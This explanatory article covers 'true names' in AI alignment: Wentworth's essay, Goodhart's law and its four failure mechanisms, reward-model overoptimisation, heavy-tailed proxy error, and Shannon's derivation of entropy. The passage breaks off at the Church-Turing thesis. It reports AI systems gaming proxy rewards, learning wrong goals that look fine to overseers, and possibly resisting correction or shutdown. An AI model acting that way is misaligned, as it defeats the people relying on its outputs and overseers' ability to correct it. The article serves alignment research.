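# True names: definitions that stay accurate under optimisation and in new conditions

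## What a true name is and what it is for

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, a true name is a mathematical definition of an intuitive concept that keeps its intended meaning even when a powerful system optimises for it or when it is applied far from the cases that first suggested it. The phrase got this sense from John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (March 2022). Wentworth works in agent foundations, research that tries to define agency, goals, optimisation and related concepts mathematically. He wrote the essay for newcomers who could not see why anyone would think engineers had to face such philosophical-sounding questions. He judged that it mostly failed, because it gave the abstract reasons without following the paths by which researchers actually arrive at those questions.

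The phrase is much older. In folklore, a true name expresses the nature of its bearer, and whoever learns it gains power over that bearer. Isis tricks the Egyptian sun god Ra into revealing his true name, and so puts her son Horus on the throne. The girl in the Rumpelstiltskin tale frees herself from her supernatural helper by learning his name. Fantasy writers adopted the idea, including Ursula K. Le Guin, whose Earthsea stories began to appear in 1964. Her apprentice wizard Ged sits in a tower memorising lists of names before the ink fades at midnight, because magic in Earthsea depends on knowing the true names of things. The alignment sense keeps the idea that the right definition of a thing gives much more power over it than the everyday word does.

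### Proxies under pressure

Wentworth's main illustration is what he calls "a story" about a Soviet nail factory. Planners told the factory to make as many nails as possible, rewarding high numbers and punishing low ones. Within a few years it was turning out huge quantities of tiny nails, more like thumbtacks, that were useless for nailing things. The planners then rewarded total weight instead, and within a few more years the factory was making big lumps of steel that were also useless. The argument doesn't depend on the factory having existed, and the heavy nail seems to come from a joke, a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* in which two cranes hold up one gigantic nail and the manager gets a medal for exceeding his tonnage.

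The planners wanted nails that people could use. This is the intended concept, what people mean before anyone writes down a formal definition. The number of nails and their total weight are proxies, measures that track the intended concept in familiar cases but not in all of them. When a factory isn't paid by the number of nails it makes, more nails does mean more useful nails.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone or something selects options for scoring high on a measure. A planner who picks whichever of two production plans makes more nails applies little pressure, while one who picks the highest-scoring of a million plans applies a lot. The million plans are likely to include one that reaches an enormous count by making the nails worthless. Goodhart's law describes this tendency for a proxy to stop tracking what people wanted from it once they optimise it. *Why Agent Foundations?*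 gives food as another example. Food that looks good usually is good, in the sense that the person looking would still think so with fuller information. But when people optimise hard for looks, they get food for Instagram, such as a milkshake or burger arranged like a bouquet, which is impractical to eat and fairly mediocre.

A proxy can also fail when nobody is optimising for it, because of distribution shift. This is a difference between the cases in which people developed a definition or system and the cases in which they use it. Wentworth's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, and for most of human history the drives it produced served fitness well enough. After people invented condoms, the drives stayed much as they were but no longer led to the same reproductive result.

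Wentworth thinks many people are basically wrong to conclude that every definition is an imperfect proxy that will eventually fail under optimisation, as Goodhart's law predicts. His counterexample comes from secure electronics, where a leaked signal can reveal a secret even if the correlation between them is zero, but not if their mutual information is zero (full statistical independence).

### Two wordings of the definition

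The essay defines a true name twice. It first describes a mathematical formulation robust enough to withstand a lot of optimisation pressure, and near the end describes one that "robustly generalizes as intended". Wentworth treats surviving optimisation as a special case of generalising well, because optimisation by default pushes things into conditions nobody had in mind. Under a quota, for example, the factory moves from ordinary nails to thumbtacks, where count and usefulness were never correlated. On this reading, Goodhart's law describes a proxy that fails to generalise, and optimisation only pushes it into the conditions where it fails. Contraception is also a failure to generalise, but with a different cause.

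A small calculation makes the point sharper. A reader had objected that nobody can meet an exact definition in a physical system, and Wentworth answered that being slightly off is harmless as long as it is slight everywhere. Write *u(x)* for the true value of an option *x* and *p(x)* for its score on the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whatever the option. Let *x̂* be the option with the highest proxy score and *x\** the one with the highest true value. Then

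*u(x̂) ≥ p(x̂) − ε ≥ p(x\*) − ε ≥ u(x\*) − 2ε.*

The outer steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that *x̂* scores best on the proxy. However strong the optimisation, it loses at most 2ε of true value. A large loss is therefore possible only if the proxy is badly wrong on at least one option. This happens in real cases of Goodhart's law, where an approximation is fine within some region and worthless well outside it.

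The calculation requires the bound to hold whatever the option, including options that nobody has thought of yet. Checking familiar options, however carefully, does not establish that, so Wentworth wants mathematics and not just a measure with a good record. We can see which assumptions a proof depends on, but a good record may depend on any number of things that past cases happened to share.

A definition can be mathematically exact and still be wrong, as zero correlation is when used to define secrecy. A candidate definition is a formal definition that someone has proposed but nobody has yet shown to be robust. *Why Agent Foundations?* offers a hint and a test for whether a candidate is a true name. The hint is that a true name should turn up in many places, so that people who study different instances of the concept can abstract the same formulation from any of them. The test, which Wentworth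 calls the acid test, is to show by both proof and experiment that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. This test is demanding, but researchers also learn from it how widely the definition applies.

### Where alignment needs such definitions

Wentworth introduces alignment by considering a strategy he calls "the obvious stupid idea". People label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI system to produce the good ones. His description is deliberately general and covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training moves the model towards outputs like those they rated highly. He grants that the strategy can run efficiently at scale and asks what would still go wrong.

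One problem is that people sometimes label bad things as good, so training selects for things that look good to people. Weak optimisation does little harm here, because looks are a decent guide. With a powerful system, the result is like food made to look good on Instagram, but on a much larger scale. Wentworth imagines a Potemkin village the size of the world that looks amazing but has nothing behind the facade, perhaps not even living humans, because even people who are generally happy sometimes look in ways that the labellers mark down.

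The other problem would remain even if every label were perfect. Training selects a system for its behaviour in the training environment, so the system may learn a goal that matches the labels only there. In a new environment, the learned goal can diverge from the labels, as human drives diverged from reproductive fitness, and the system then optimises hard for the learned goal. With both bad labels and a wrongly learned goal, the results look fine at first glance, so a developer who watches for bad results may see nothing to fix.

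Each problem calls for its own definitions. The direct remedy for labels that reward appearances would be a true name for human values, "insofar as such a thing exists", as Wentworth adds. Failing that, he thinks a pointer to human values might do, meaning something that could generate the definition automatically, as an efficient market determines what a useful nail is without anybody writing it down. Researchers could also define a substitute, such as "do what I mean" or corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown and does not work to prevent them. True names for optimisers and goals would help with a wrongly learned goal. A researcher could use them to inspect a trained system directly for an inner optimiser, a part that pursues a goal of its own, and compare that goal with the intended one. Ideally the same technique would work on physical systems such as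 people, which would be one way to build the pointer to their values.

None of this proves that alignment needs such definitions, and Wentworth does not claim that it does. People solved the problem of getting decent nails, mainly through markets and reputation, long before economists had a robust theory of either. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong by accident, and did great damage, because it is rarely obvious which parts of a working arrangement make it work. Wentworth worries that if a developer stumbled on something close to a successful alignment technique and accidentally spoiled it, nobody would find out until it was too late unless they had the right definition. He also asserts that there is lots of evidence against a lucky success, mostly from similar problems that did not solve themselves, but he leaves that evidence for another essay.

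A reader's reply seems to put the stakes more fairly. The reader argued that luck and true names are the ends of a scale, and that nobody knows how strongly capable systems will tend to resist correction, or at what level of capability this will start. If the tendency is weak, ordinary training and oversight may be enough. The stronger it is, the better the methods have to be, and a true name is necessary only at the far end of the scale. Wentworth's argument is most convincing for systems near that end.

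### Why one definition calls for others

According to *Why Agent Foundations?*, researchers who look for a definition of human values or corrigibility soon end up looking for definitions of lower-level concepts: optimisation, goals, world models (a system's internal picture of its surroundings), abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness. Embeddedness means that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Traditional models of rational action, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them, instead treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment and acting on it from outside. An embedded agent's models of the world have to fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as another physical system, made of parts that can change and can work against each other.

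A reader of Wentworth's essay could see how human values lead to goals, but not how they lead to the rest of that list, and expected them to lead to ethics instead. Wentworth replied with an invented conversation. A philosopher begins a thought experiment in which Alice and Bob both want an apple, and an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what wanting is. The philosopher starts to say that it is a feeling, but the researcher needs a mathematical definition. They settle for the moment on a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person prefers it. Wanting the apple then means, all else equal, accepting trades that bring it and refusing trades that lose it. In other words, Alice and Bob are each optimising to get the apple. The philosopher objects that wanting is not purely a matter of behaviour, but lets the point pass.

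The researcher, who is trying to write the example as a computer program, now has to know what goes into the utility function. The standard answer is variables in Alice's and Bob's world models, which correspond to things in the world. But the mathematics of belief describes how to update probabilities over variables and does not by itself tie any variable to an apple. Making that connection requires an account of what an actual apple is. Without one, Alice might want only a certain pattern in her own senses. A few questions about one ordinary verb have led to optimisation, goals, world models and the problem of which chunks of the world count as things, which Wentworth calls abstraction.

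Another reader found the researcher pedantic, since a program can represent an apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and set Alice's utility to 1 when the owner is Alice and 0 otherwise. This works for the thought experiment because the programmer has put the apple there and labelled it, but an AI system that acts in the physical world gets no such label. A third reader asked why alignment needs robust definitions when reinforcement learning researchers speak of agents, actions and rewards every day without them. One answer follows from the essay's argument. In most engineering, a loose definition leads to a visibly bad result and somebody tightens it, but the failures Wentworth fears look like successes.

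He had another reason for wanting several definitions at once. He gave the example of someone trying to define force in 1665. They could measure it by the stretch of a spring, but it is unclear why they should trust that measure in new situations. Much of today's trust in the concept comes from the very robust relation between force, mass and acceleration, which nobody could state before defining all three.

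### Whether robustness is the essence

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, mostly agreed with the essay but objected to its definition, which originally called a true name "sufficiently precise" to withstand optimisation pressure. Garrabrant replied that precision, on one understanding of the word, is the opposite of generality, and that true names seem, if anything, to lean towards generality. He thought robustness was much closer but still wrong, because it is a consequence of having a true name and not what makes something a true name. He compared this to defining inertia as "it resists pushing", which is true of a heavy object but is not the definition of inertia.

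Wentworth conceded the first point and changed "precise" to "robust" in the text. He partly conceded the second, agreeing that robustness is not the true name of true names but suggesting that it might be a sufficient condition. If so, a definition that holds up everywhere is good enough to use, whatever the deeper explanation of why it holds up. Garrabrant's objection still matters in practice, because checking for robustness can rule out a proposed definition but gives very little help in writing a new one.

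The work therefore has to start by stating what the definition must withstand. Researchers can sometimes derive a candidate from these requirements, and it earns more trust if independent derivations lead to the same formula. Where the danger is an adversary, meaning anything that searches for cases that satisfy a definition but defeat its purpose, the definition itself can include the adversary. Concepts like the apple are harder to define because they also have to refer to something in the world. Researchers then look for counterexamples, as they have for candidate definitions of knowledge, optimisation, impact and corrigibility. A definition that survives this search still has to hold in a real system, where a proof's assumptions may be false. Some intended concepts may have no true name, and people then have to decide how much they can safely rely on an imperfect one.

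## Stating what the definition has to withstand

Requiring a definition to be "robust" is too vague. A definition of a useful nail may be good enough for an inspector who rejects bad batches but fail badly as a factory quota, so the requirement depends on what people will do with the definition and how hard anyone will search for its mistakes. If *U* is the intended value of an option and *V* is its score under a candidate definition, the requirement is a limit on where *V* may differ from *U*, and by how much.

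### Four uses of a definition

The examples in *Why Agent Foundations?* involve four uses of a definition. A definition of human values would be a target for a system to maximise. Zero mutual information between a radio signal and a device's internal signals is a constraint, and engineers may build any device that meets it. A definition of a goal or an optimiser would be a test for trained systems. In Wentworth's acid test, the definition is the hypothesis of a theorem, and a proof derives the other properties people expect of the concept from it.

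Targets need the most accuracy. The system takes whichever reachable option has the highest *V*, so one badly overrated option can ruin the result. A target must also rank gambles correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified if it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. The right ordering of outcomes is enough for choices between certain outcomes, but not for a system that maximises its expected score. Suppose three outcomes have *U* of 0, 1 and 1.5 and *V* of 0, 1 and 100. The order is the same, but an even chance of the worst or the best outcome is worth 0.75 by *U* and 50 by *V*. The system will therefore prefer that gamble to the certainty of the middle outcome, which is worth 1 by both.

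Every design that satisfies a constraint has to be acceptable, because a system that optimises within the constraint may end up with any of them. Zero correlation fails as a definition of secrecy because some devices satisfy it and still leak information. Wrongly excluding good designs is a loss, but it isn't dangerous as long as a useful design remains. A constraint does not have to rank the designs it allows, so it can be easier to define than a target. Engineers can rarely meet an equation exactly, though, so they also need to know that a small violation does little harm.

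A test has to work on the systems that training produces, using quantities that researchers can measure. How much a pass means depends partly on what share of trained systems are bad. Suppose 99 of every 100 trained systems have a wrong goal, and the test passes all the sound systems and a tenth of the others. About 91% of the systems that pass will then have a wrong goal, and developers who retrain until something passes will usually end up with one of those. If they train directly on the test result, they make the test itself a target of optimisation.

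The hypothesis of a theorem has to be strong enough to imply the conclusion and weak enough for real systems to satisfy it. The proof then covers every system that meets the hypothesis, including ones nobody has imagined. If the conclusion fails in practice, people at least learn that one of the stated assumptions was false. For physical systems, the theorem also needs a version that tolerates small deviations from its assumptions.

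### Close on every option, or close on average

Wentworth's 2ε bound assumes that *V* is within ε of *U* on every option. A similar bound requires limits on *V*'s error for only two options, which shows more clearly what a target has to get right. If *V* overestimates the option with the highest *V* by at most *a* and underestimates the option with the highest *U* by at most *b*, then by the same steps a system that maximises *V* loses at most *a + b* of true value. When both errors are ε, this is the 2ε bound. No tighter bound is possible in general, because if two options are worth 1 and 1 − 2ε, errors of size ε can give both a score of 1 − ε, and the system may choose the worse one.

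Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. Nobody knows in advance which option will score highest, so the definition must not overestimate any available option by much. It has to avoid large underestimates only for the best option, or for another that is good enough. A definition can therefore underrate unfamiliar options, as long as it still gives a high score to at least one good option.

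This is why Wentworth treats Goodhart failures as failures of generalisation, not approximation. But the options on which *V* is badly wrong can be ordinary, because a definition that is accurate on the options people happened to check can still be wrong on others that look just like them.

Low average error gives no protection against this. Suppose *V* equals *U* on all but one of a million options, and neither exceeds 1 on those. On the remaining option, *V* is 10 and *U* is −100. The error there is 110, so the mean error is only 0.00011. A system that maximises *V* will always select that option, but a tester who checks 1,000 options at random will miss it 99.9% of the time, and would have to check 950,000 different options to have a 95% chance of finding it.

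The same definition is much safer under weaker optimisation. A system that draws 1,000 options at random and takes the highest-scoring one picks the disastrous option in 0.1% of runs. If it draws 100,000, it picks that option in 10% of runs. A definition can therefore have a good record under weak optimisation and still fail almost certainly under strong optimisation, even though the set of options hasn't changed.

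### Four mechanisms of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relation between a proxy and a goal breaks down under optimisation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A better definition helps with all four, but to different degrees.

In the regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. An employer who hires the applicant with the highest test score gets someone who is probably able but probably also got lucky on the day. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this with the optimiser's curse: even if the estimate for each option is unbiased, the estimate for the winning option is too high on average. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. The effect can still be mild.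 If the noise is well behaved, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, and *Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayes' rule to correct for the expected disappointment. A better definition removes noise from defining slightly the wrong thing, but it can't remove errors in measuring the right thing.

Extremal failures happen when selection moves into a region where the old relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of height and wind speed, whose relation changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A formula that is correct within that layer is wrong above it. The formula can also be too simple to begin with. Suppose the true relation is *U = x − 0.001x³* and people have only seen values of *x* between 0 and 1. They may reasonably write *V = x*, which is never off by more than 0.001 in that range. A system that maximises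 *V* and can push *x* to 40 will do so, and *V* will be 40 while *U* is −24. A definition that is right everywhere prevents extremal failures, which is the main reason for wanting a true name.

In the causal case, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better. A definition of answer quality that did not refer to length would fix this.

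Manheim and Garrabrant also give a causal case that better definitions alone would not fix. A planner uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but a large number of windmills changes the wind. The model may have been accurate before the windmills were built, and "energy produced" may be the right target, but the planner fails to predict the windmills' effect. The definition has to apply to the world as it will be after the action, and the system also needs a causal model, which a definition of the goal doesn't supply.

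Adversarial failures involve another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the reward. If the authorities had been able to pay for a reduction in the number of living cobras, breeding them would have earned nothing.

An agent can also exploit a metric without any payment. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus a separate quantity *X*. An agent filters the cases first, keeping those in which the product of *X* and the agent's own goal is high. If *X* averages zero, then in most of the remaining cases *X* and the agent's goal are both high or both low. When the regulator then selects for a high metric, it favours high *X*, and so unknowingly selects for the agent's goal.

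*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection seems right for writing a requirement. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that adversaries cause failures through the other mechanisms. If *V* is close to *U* on every option, the 2ε bound holds whoever proposed the winning option. An adversary matters because it can target a mistake that a random sample would almost never find, so evidence that mistakes are rare is no longer reassuring.

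*Embedded Agency* adds that the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. This makes testing difficult, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates. Its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and it warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

### How large the rare errors are

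Noise alone can make optimisation useless, even with no change of regime and no adversary. Whether it does depends on the tails of the error, which describe how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A normal distribution has light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and a very large total is usually due to one extreme value.

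Suppose *U* is standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and *V* is *U* plus an independent error. If the error is also standard normal, *U* and the error each contribute half of *V* on average. An option with *V* = 10 therefore has an expected *U* of 5.

Now let the error follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavy tails. Far from the centre, its density falls roughly as 1/*x*⁴. A score of 10 is then almost always due to a large error, because an error of that size is far more probable than an unusually high *U*. A high score still raises the expected *U* slightly. If *U* has the value *u*, the error must be *V − u*, and the density there is about 1 + 4*u*/*V* times the density at *V*. Since *U* has mean 0 and variance 1, averaging *u* with that weight gives an expected *U* of about 4/*V*, which is 0.4 at *V* = 10.

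| Score *V* | Expected *U*, normal error of variance 1 | Expected *U*, normal error of variance 3 | Expected *U*, Student-t error of variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.1 |

This Student-t distribution has a variance of 3, so the middle column of results gives a fairer comparison. Of the two proxies whose error has variance 3, the heavy-tailed one is better at a score of 3. Its expected *U* peaks at about 1 near that score, then falls as the score rises. High scores are also much easier to find with Student-t error, where about one option in 900 scores 10 or more, compared with about one in 1.3 trillion with standard normal error. Even a modest search would quickly reach scores at which the proxy is almost worthless.

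Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for *V* above a rising threshold, assuming that the error is independent of *U*. If the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense and the tail of *U* is sufficiently lighter, the expected *U* falls back to its average over all options, so extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and *U* has no upper limit, the expected *U* grows without limit.

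El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead measure failure by the correlation between *U* and *V* among the options in the top fraction α by score. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation is near zero, so more optimisation is useless, and strong Goodhart when it is negative, so more optimisation does harm. They assume the error is independent of *U* in all but their worst case.

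With normal *U* and normal error, the correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, but extremely slowly. With *U* spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential error, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some point and the expected *U* stops rising. If the error instead follows a power law, with density falling as *x*^−β and β > 3, the correlation becomes negative. The expected *U* then rises at first, falls sharply, and eventually returns to the average it has without optimisation.

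The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. If a power-law error exceeds some large amount *x*, it does so by *x*/(β − 2) on average, so the average overshoot grows with *x*. An option with a low *U* needs a larger error to reach the threshold *m*, so it tends to land further above *m*. Once it reaches *m*, its expected score is *m* + (*m* − *U*)/(β − 2), which is higher for worse options.

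When *U* also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If *U*'s tail is heavier, the correlation among top options goes to 1, so *V* is an excellent guide where selection is strongest. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative.

Based on cases with thick-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation over all options. By this rule, people could safely select roughly the top half with a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% with 0.99, but they would need 0.99995 to select the top 1%. The rule is too strict to apply generally, since their results differ a lot between distributions. In one example where both *U* and the error follow power laws, the harm appears only when people select about one option in four million.

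### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that reward models violate it in practice. If a definition leaves out something people care about, its errors depend heavily on how much of that thing an option sacrifices. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that independent error cannot drive the expected *U* to minus infinity, and that other researchers had already formalised how optimising for one goal can harm another. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises part of that work, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, as showing that using resources optimally for a goal that omits some of people's preferences can be catastrophic.

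El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how badly a proxy can fail when its error depends on *U*. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of *U*, so the proxy looks equally reliable for good and bad options. But the tail of the error gets thicker as *U* decreases, so the highest scores come mostly from terrible options, and the expected *U* falls without limit as the threshold rises.

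They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past content will shape a user's stated preferences. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction at any setting was 56,539. The setting that scored highest on the designers' measure, at 61,099, achieved a true satisfaction of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the setting with the best score can give a very bad result even when the measure correlates fairly strongly with the true goal.

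Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define the outcomes mainly by what happens to the expected *U* as the threshold on *V* rises:

- No Goodhart: it goes to its maximum, and *V* stays positively correlated with *U*.
- Benign: it goes to its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero.
- Weak: it stays below some level short of the maximum.
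- Strong: it goes to its minimum.

The change of definition changes the label for some cases. Normal *U* with independent normal error was labelled a very weak Goodhart's law in 2024 and benign in 2025. Bounded *U* with independent power-law error was labelled strong in 2024, because the correlation turned negative, and weak in 2025, because the expected *U* returns to its average rather than its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" in another sense, for cases in which *U* has a heavier tail than the error. A requirement should therefore state the quantity that matters rather than a label. For a target, that quantity is usually the expected *U* of the selected option.

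Majka and El-Mhamdi's first result assumes that *U* and the error are jointly normal, with variances *A* and *B* and covariance *C*. For a high threshold *m*, the expected *U* of the selected options is about *m(A + C)/(A + B + 2C)*. If *U* varies more than the error does, this grows without limit as *m* rises, whatever the covariance, so the outcome is benign. Without this condition, the expected *U* can fall as *m* rises, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. For example, with *A* = 1, *B* = 4 and *C* = −1.5, the formula gives −*m*/4.

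In the second result, *U* is exponential, with a minimum of 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where *U* is smallest. The expected *U* then falls to its minimum, so the outcome is strong. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. In one version of the model, the expected *U* for scores above 100 is about 0.0001, and making the error's tail lighter by one power reduces this to about 0.000001. Light tails are therefore reassuring only if we also know something about how the errors relate to the goal.

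That knowledge is hard to get from samples. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors have light tails too. Samples of that size also contain little direct evidence about errors that occur once in a million texts.

### Writing the specification

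A specification must first state which options are in scope. For a nail quota, these might be all the production plans the factory could carry out with its present steel and machines, including plans nobody has proposed. If the scope covers only plans like last year's, a definition can meet the specification and still reward the factory for making thumbtacks. If the factory could change the measurement itself, for example by falsifying the count, the scope should include that too.

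The stronger the search, the rarer bad options must be. Suppose a fraction *q* of options are dangerously overrated and a system takes the best of *n* random draws. The chance that it draws at least one of them is at most *nq*. To keep this below 1% with a million draws, *q* must be below one in 100 million. A tester using random checks would need about 300 million of them, with no dangerously overrated options found, to be 95% confident that *q* is that low. This calculation no longer applies against an adversary, or any search that moves deliberately towards high scores, so the limit on overestimates has to hold for every option.

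*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a similar dependence on capability in a formal model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. But for any positive number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A definition may be adequate for one system and dangerous for its successor, so the specification should state the level of capability it assumes.

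The specification also has to list the changes in conditions under which the definition must stay accurate, and what people may treat as fixed. A definition of a useful nail might have to stay accurate when a new alloy or nail guns are introduced, but not if people stop building with wood. The system itself will cause some of the changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that tests on a fixed dataset cannot show how a deployed algorithm will change its users, so a specification for a recommendation algorithm has to cover users after months of its recommendations.

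The tolerated error should be stated in units of the intended value, and its form depends on how the definition is used. For a target, it is the largest acceptable overestimate of any in-scope option's value, and how much of the best option's value people are willing to lose. For a constraint, it is the most harm that anything satisfying the constraint may do. For a test, it is the largest acceptable share of bad systems among those that pass. For the hypothesis of a theorem, it is how far a real system may depart from the assumptions before the conclusion stops being useful.

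## Deriving a definition from requirements and checking that independent routes agree

Once researchers know what a definition has to withstand, they can look for one in several ways. They can write down requirements and prove that a single formula meets them, as Claude Shannon did for uncertainty. They can start from different ideas and discover that they have defined the same thing, as happened with computation in the 1930s. They can also measure several quantities separately and find that one law connects them, as physicists did with force, mass and acceleration. All three methods have led to definitions that people now trust almost completely, but similar arguments have also made weaker definitions look better founded than they were.

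### Requirements that leave one formula

Shannon wanted to measure how uncertain someone is about an outcome when they know only the probabilities. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he asked for a measure, *H*, with three properties. It should be continuous in the probabilities. If all the outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. The third property, the grouping condition, is that if someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the original *H* should be the weighted sum of the separate values of *H*.

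His example has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Someone can pick among them directly, or first toss a fair coin to decide between the first outcome and the other two. If the coin goes against the first outcome, they choose between the remaining two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. They need this further choice only half the time, so the grouping condition gives

*H*(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = *H*(1/2, 1/2) + ½ *H*(2/3, 1/3).

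Shannon proved that the only formula with all three properties is *H* = −*K* Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *K* is a positive constant that sets the unit. With logarithms to base 2 and *K* = 1, the unit is the bit. The coin toss then contributes 1 bit and the further choice contributes half of 0.918 bits, for a total of 1.459 bits. Applying the formula directly to the three probabilities gives 0.5 + 0.528 + 0.431, which is also 1.459. Splitting off the outcome with probability 1/3 first gives 0.918 + ⅔ × 0.811, which is again 1.459.

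The proof relies mainly on the grouping condition. A choice among eight equally likely options is the same as three successive choices between two, so it must carry three times the uncertainty. Together with the requirement that *H* grows with the number of options, this means *H* must be proportional to the logarithm of that number. The formula for unequal probabilities follows from grouping equally likely options. Suppose there are six equally likely tickets, three marked A, two marked B and one marked C. Drawing a ticket settles log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. Someone who has seen only the letter still needs log₂ 3 bits to identify the ticket if the letter is A, 1 bit if it is B and none if it is C, which averages 1.126 bits. The letter therefore supplies the remaining 1.459 bits. The same argument works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to irrational ones.

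Shannon wrote that this theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification of his definitions would "reside in their implications". Some of these implications are properties anyone would expect of uncertainty. *H* is zero only when the outcome is certain, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The uncertainty about two events together is never more than the sum of their separate uncertainties, and equals it only if the events are independent, which is why mutual information can measure a leak.

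Shannon proved that among long messages of *N* symbols, the reasonably probable ones number about 2^(*NH*), however one defines "reasonably probable". The entropy *H* is therefore roughly the number of bits per symbol needed to store a message, although the three requirements he derived it from had nothing to do with storage. He also reported that three ways of estimating the redundancy of English all gave results near 50%. One was to calculate the entropy of statistical approximations to English, another was to delete letters and see whether people could restore them, and the third came from cryptography. Wentworth's acid test requires this combination of proof and experiment.

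Without the grouping condition, the formula is no longer unique. *Generalized Shannon-Khinchin Axioms and Uniqueness Theorem for Pseudo-additive Entropies* (2013) gives a later version of the requirements: continuity, a maximum at equal probabilities, no change when someone adds an impossible outcome, and grouping. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) reviews the entropies that result from keeping the first three and changing the grouping rule. One change gives Rényi entropy, ln(Σ *pᵢ^q*)/(1 − *q*), and another gives Tsallis entropy, (Σ *pᵢ^q* − 1)/(1 − *q*). Both approach Shannon's formula as *q* approaches 1.

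With *q* = 2, Rényi and Tsallis entropy are both continuous and grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, so they meet two of Shannon's three requirements. But they fail the third, his grouping rule. His example has a Rényi entropy of 1.363 bits, while the rule would require 1.424. Its Tsallis entropy is 0.611, while the rule would require 0.722.

Rényi entropy even adds up correctly over independent events. If Shannon had required only that, which would have been a natural way to word the requirement, infinitely many formulas would have met it. Someone who used Rényi entropy with *q* = 2 to plan storage for 1,000 draws from Shannon's example would set aside about 1,363 bits and need about 1,459. But the same measure is better for working out how often two independent draws will match, because it depends only on that probability.

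Other derivations also lead to Shannon's formula, but not all of them are separate evidence for it. Faddeev's theorem, which *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011) uses, starts from a different list of conditions, but the most important one is a special case of the strong additivity that Shannon had already used. Counting is a more independent route because it requires no assumptions about uncertainty. Korbel counts the possible orders of *n* draws, given how many times each outcome occurred. For 600 draws with 300, 200 and 100 of the three outcomes, the logarithm of this count is about 1.444 bits per draw, and for 60,000 draws in the same proportions it is 1.459. The count depends on how the system works, however, and Korbel shows that correlations or dependence on history can lead to other entropies.

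### Different formalisms, the same functions

In the 1920s David Hilbert asked for an effective method of deciding whether a given formula of first-order logic is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with paper and pencil in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity. A mathematician could have met Hilbert's request by producing a method that everyone recognised as effective, but proving that no such method exists required a definition of what all effective methods have in common.

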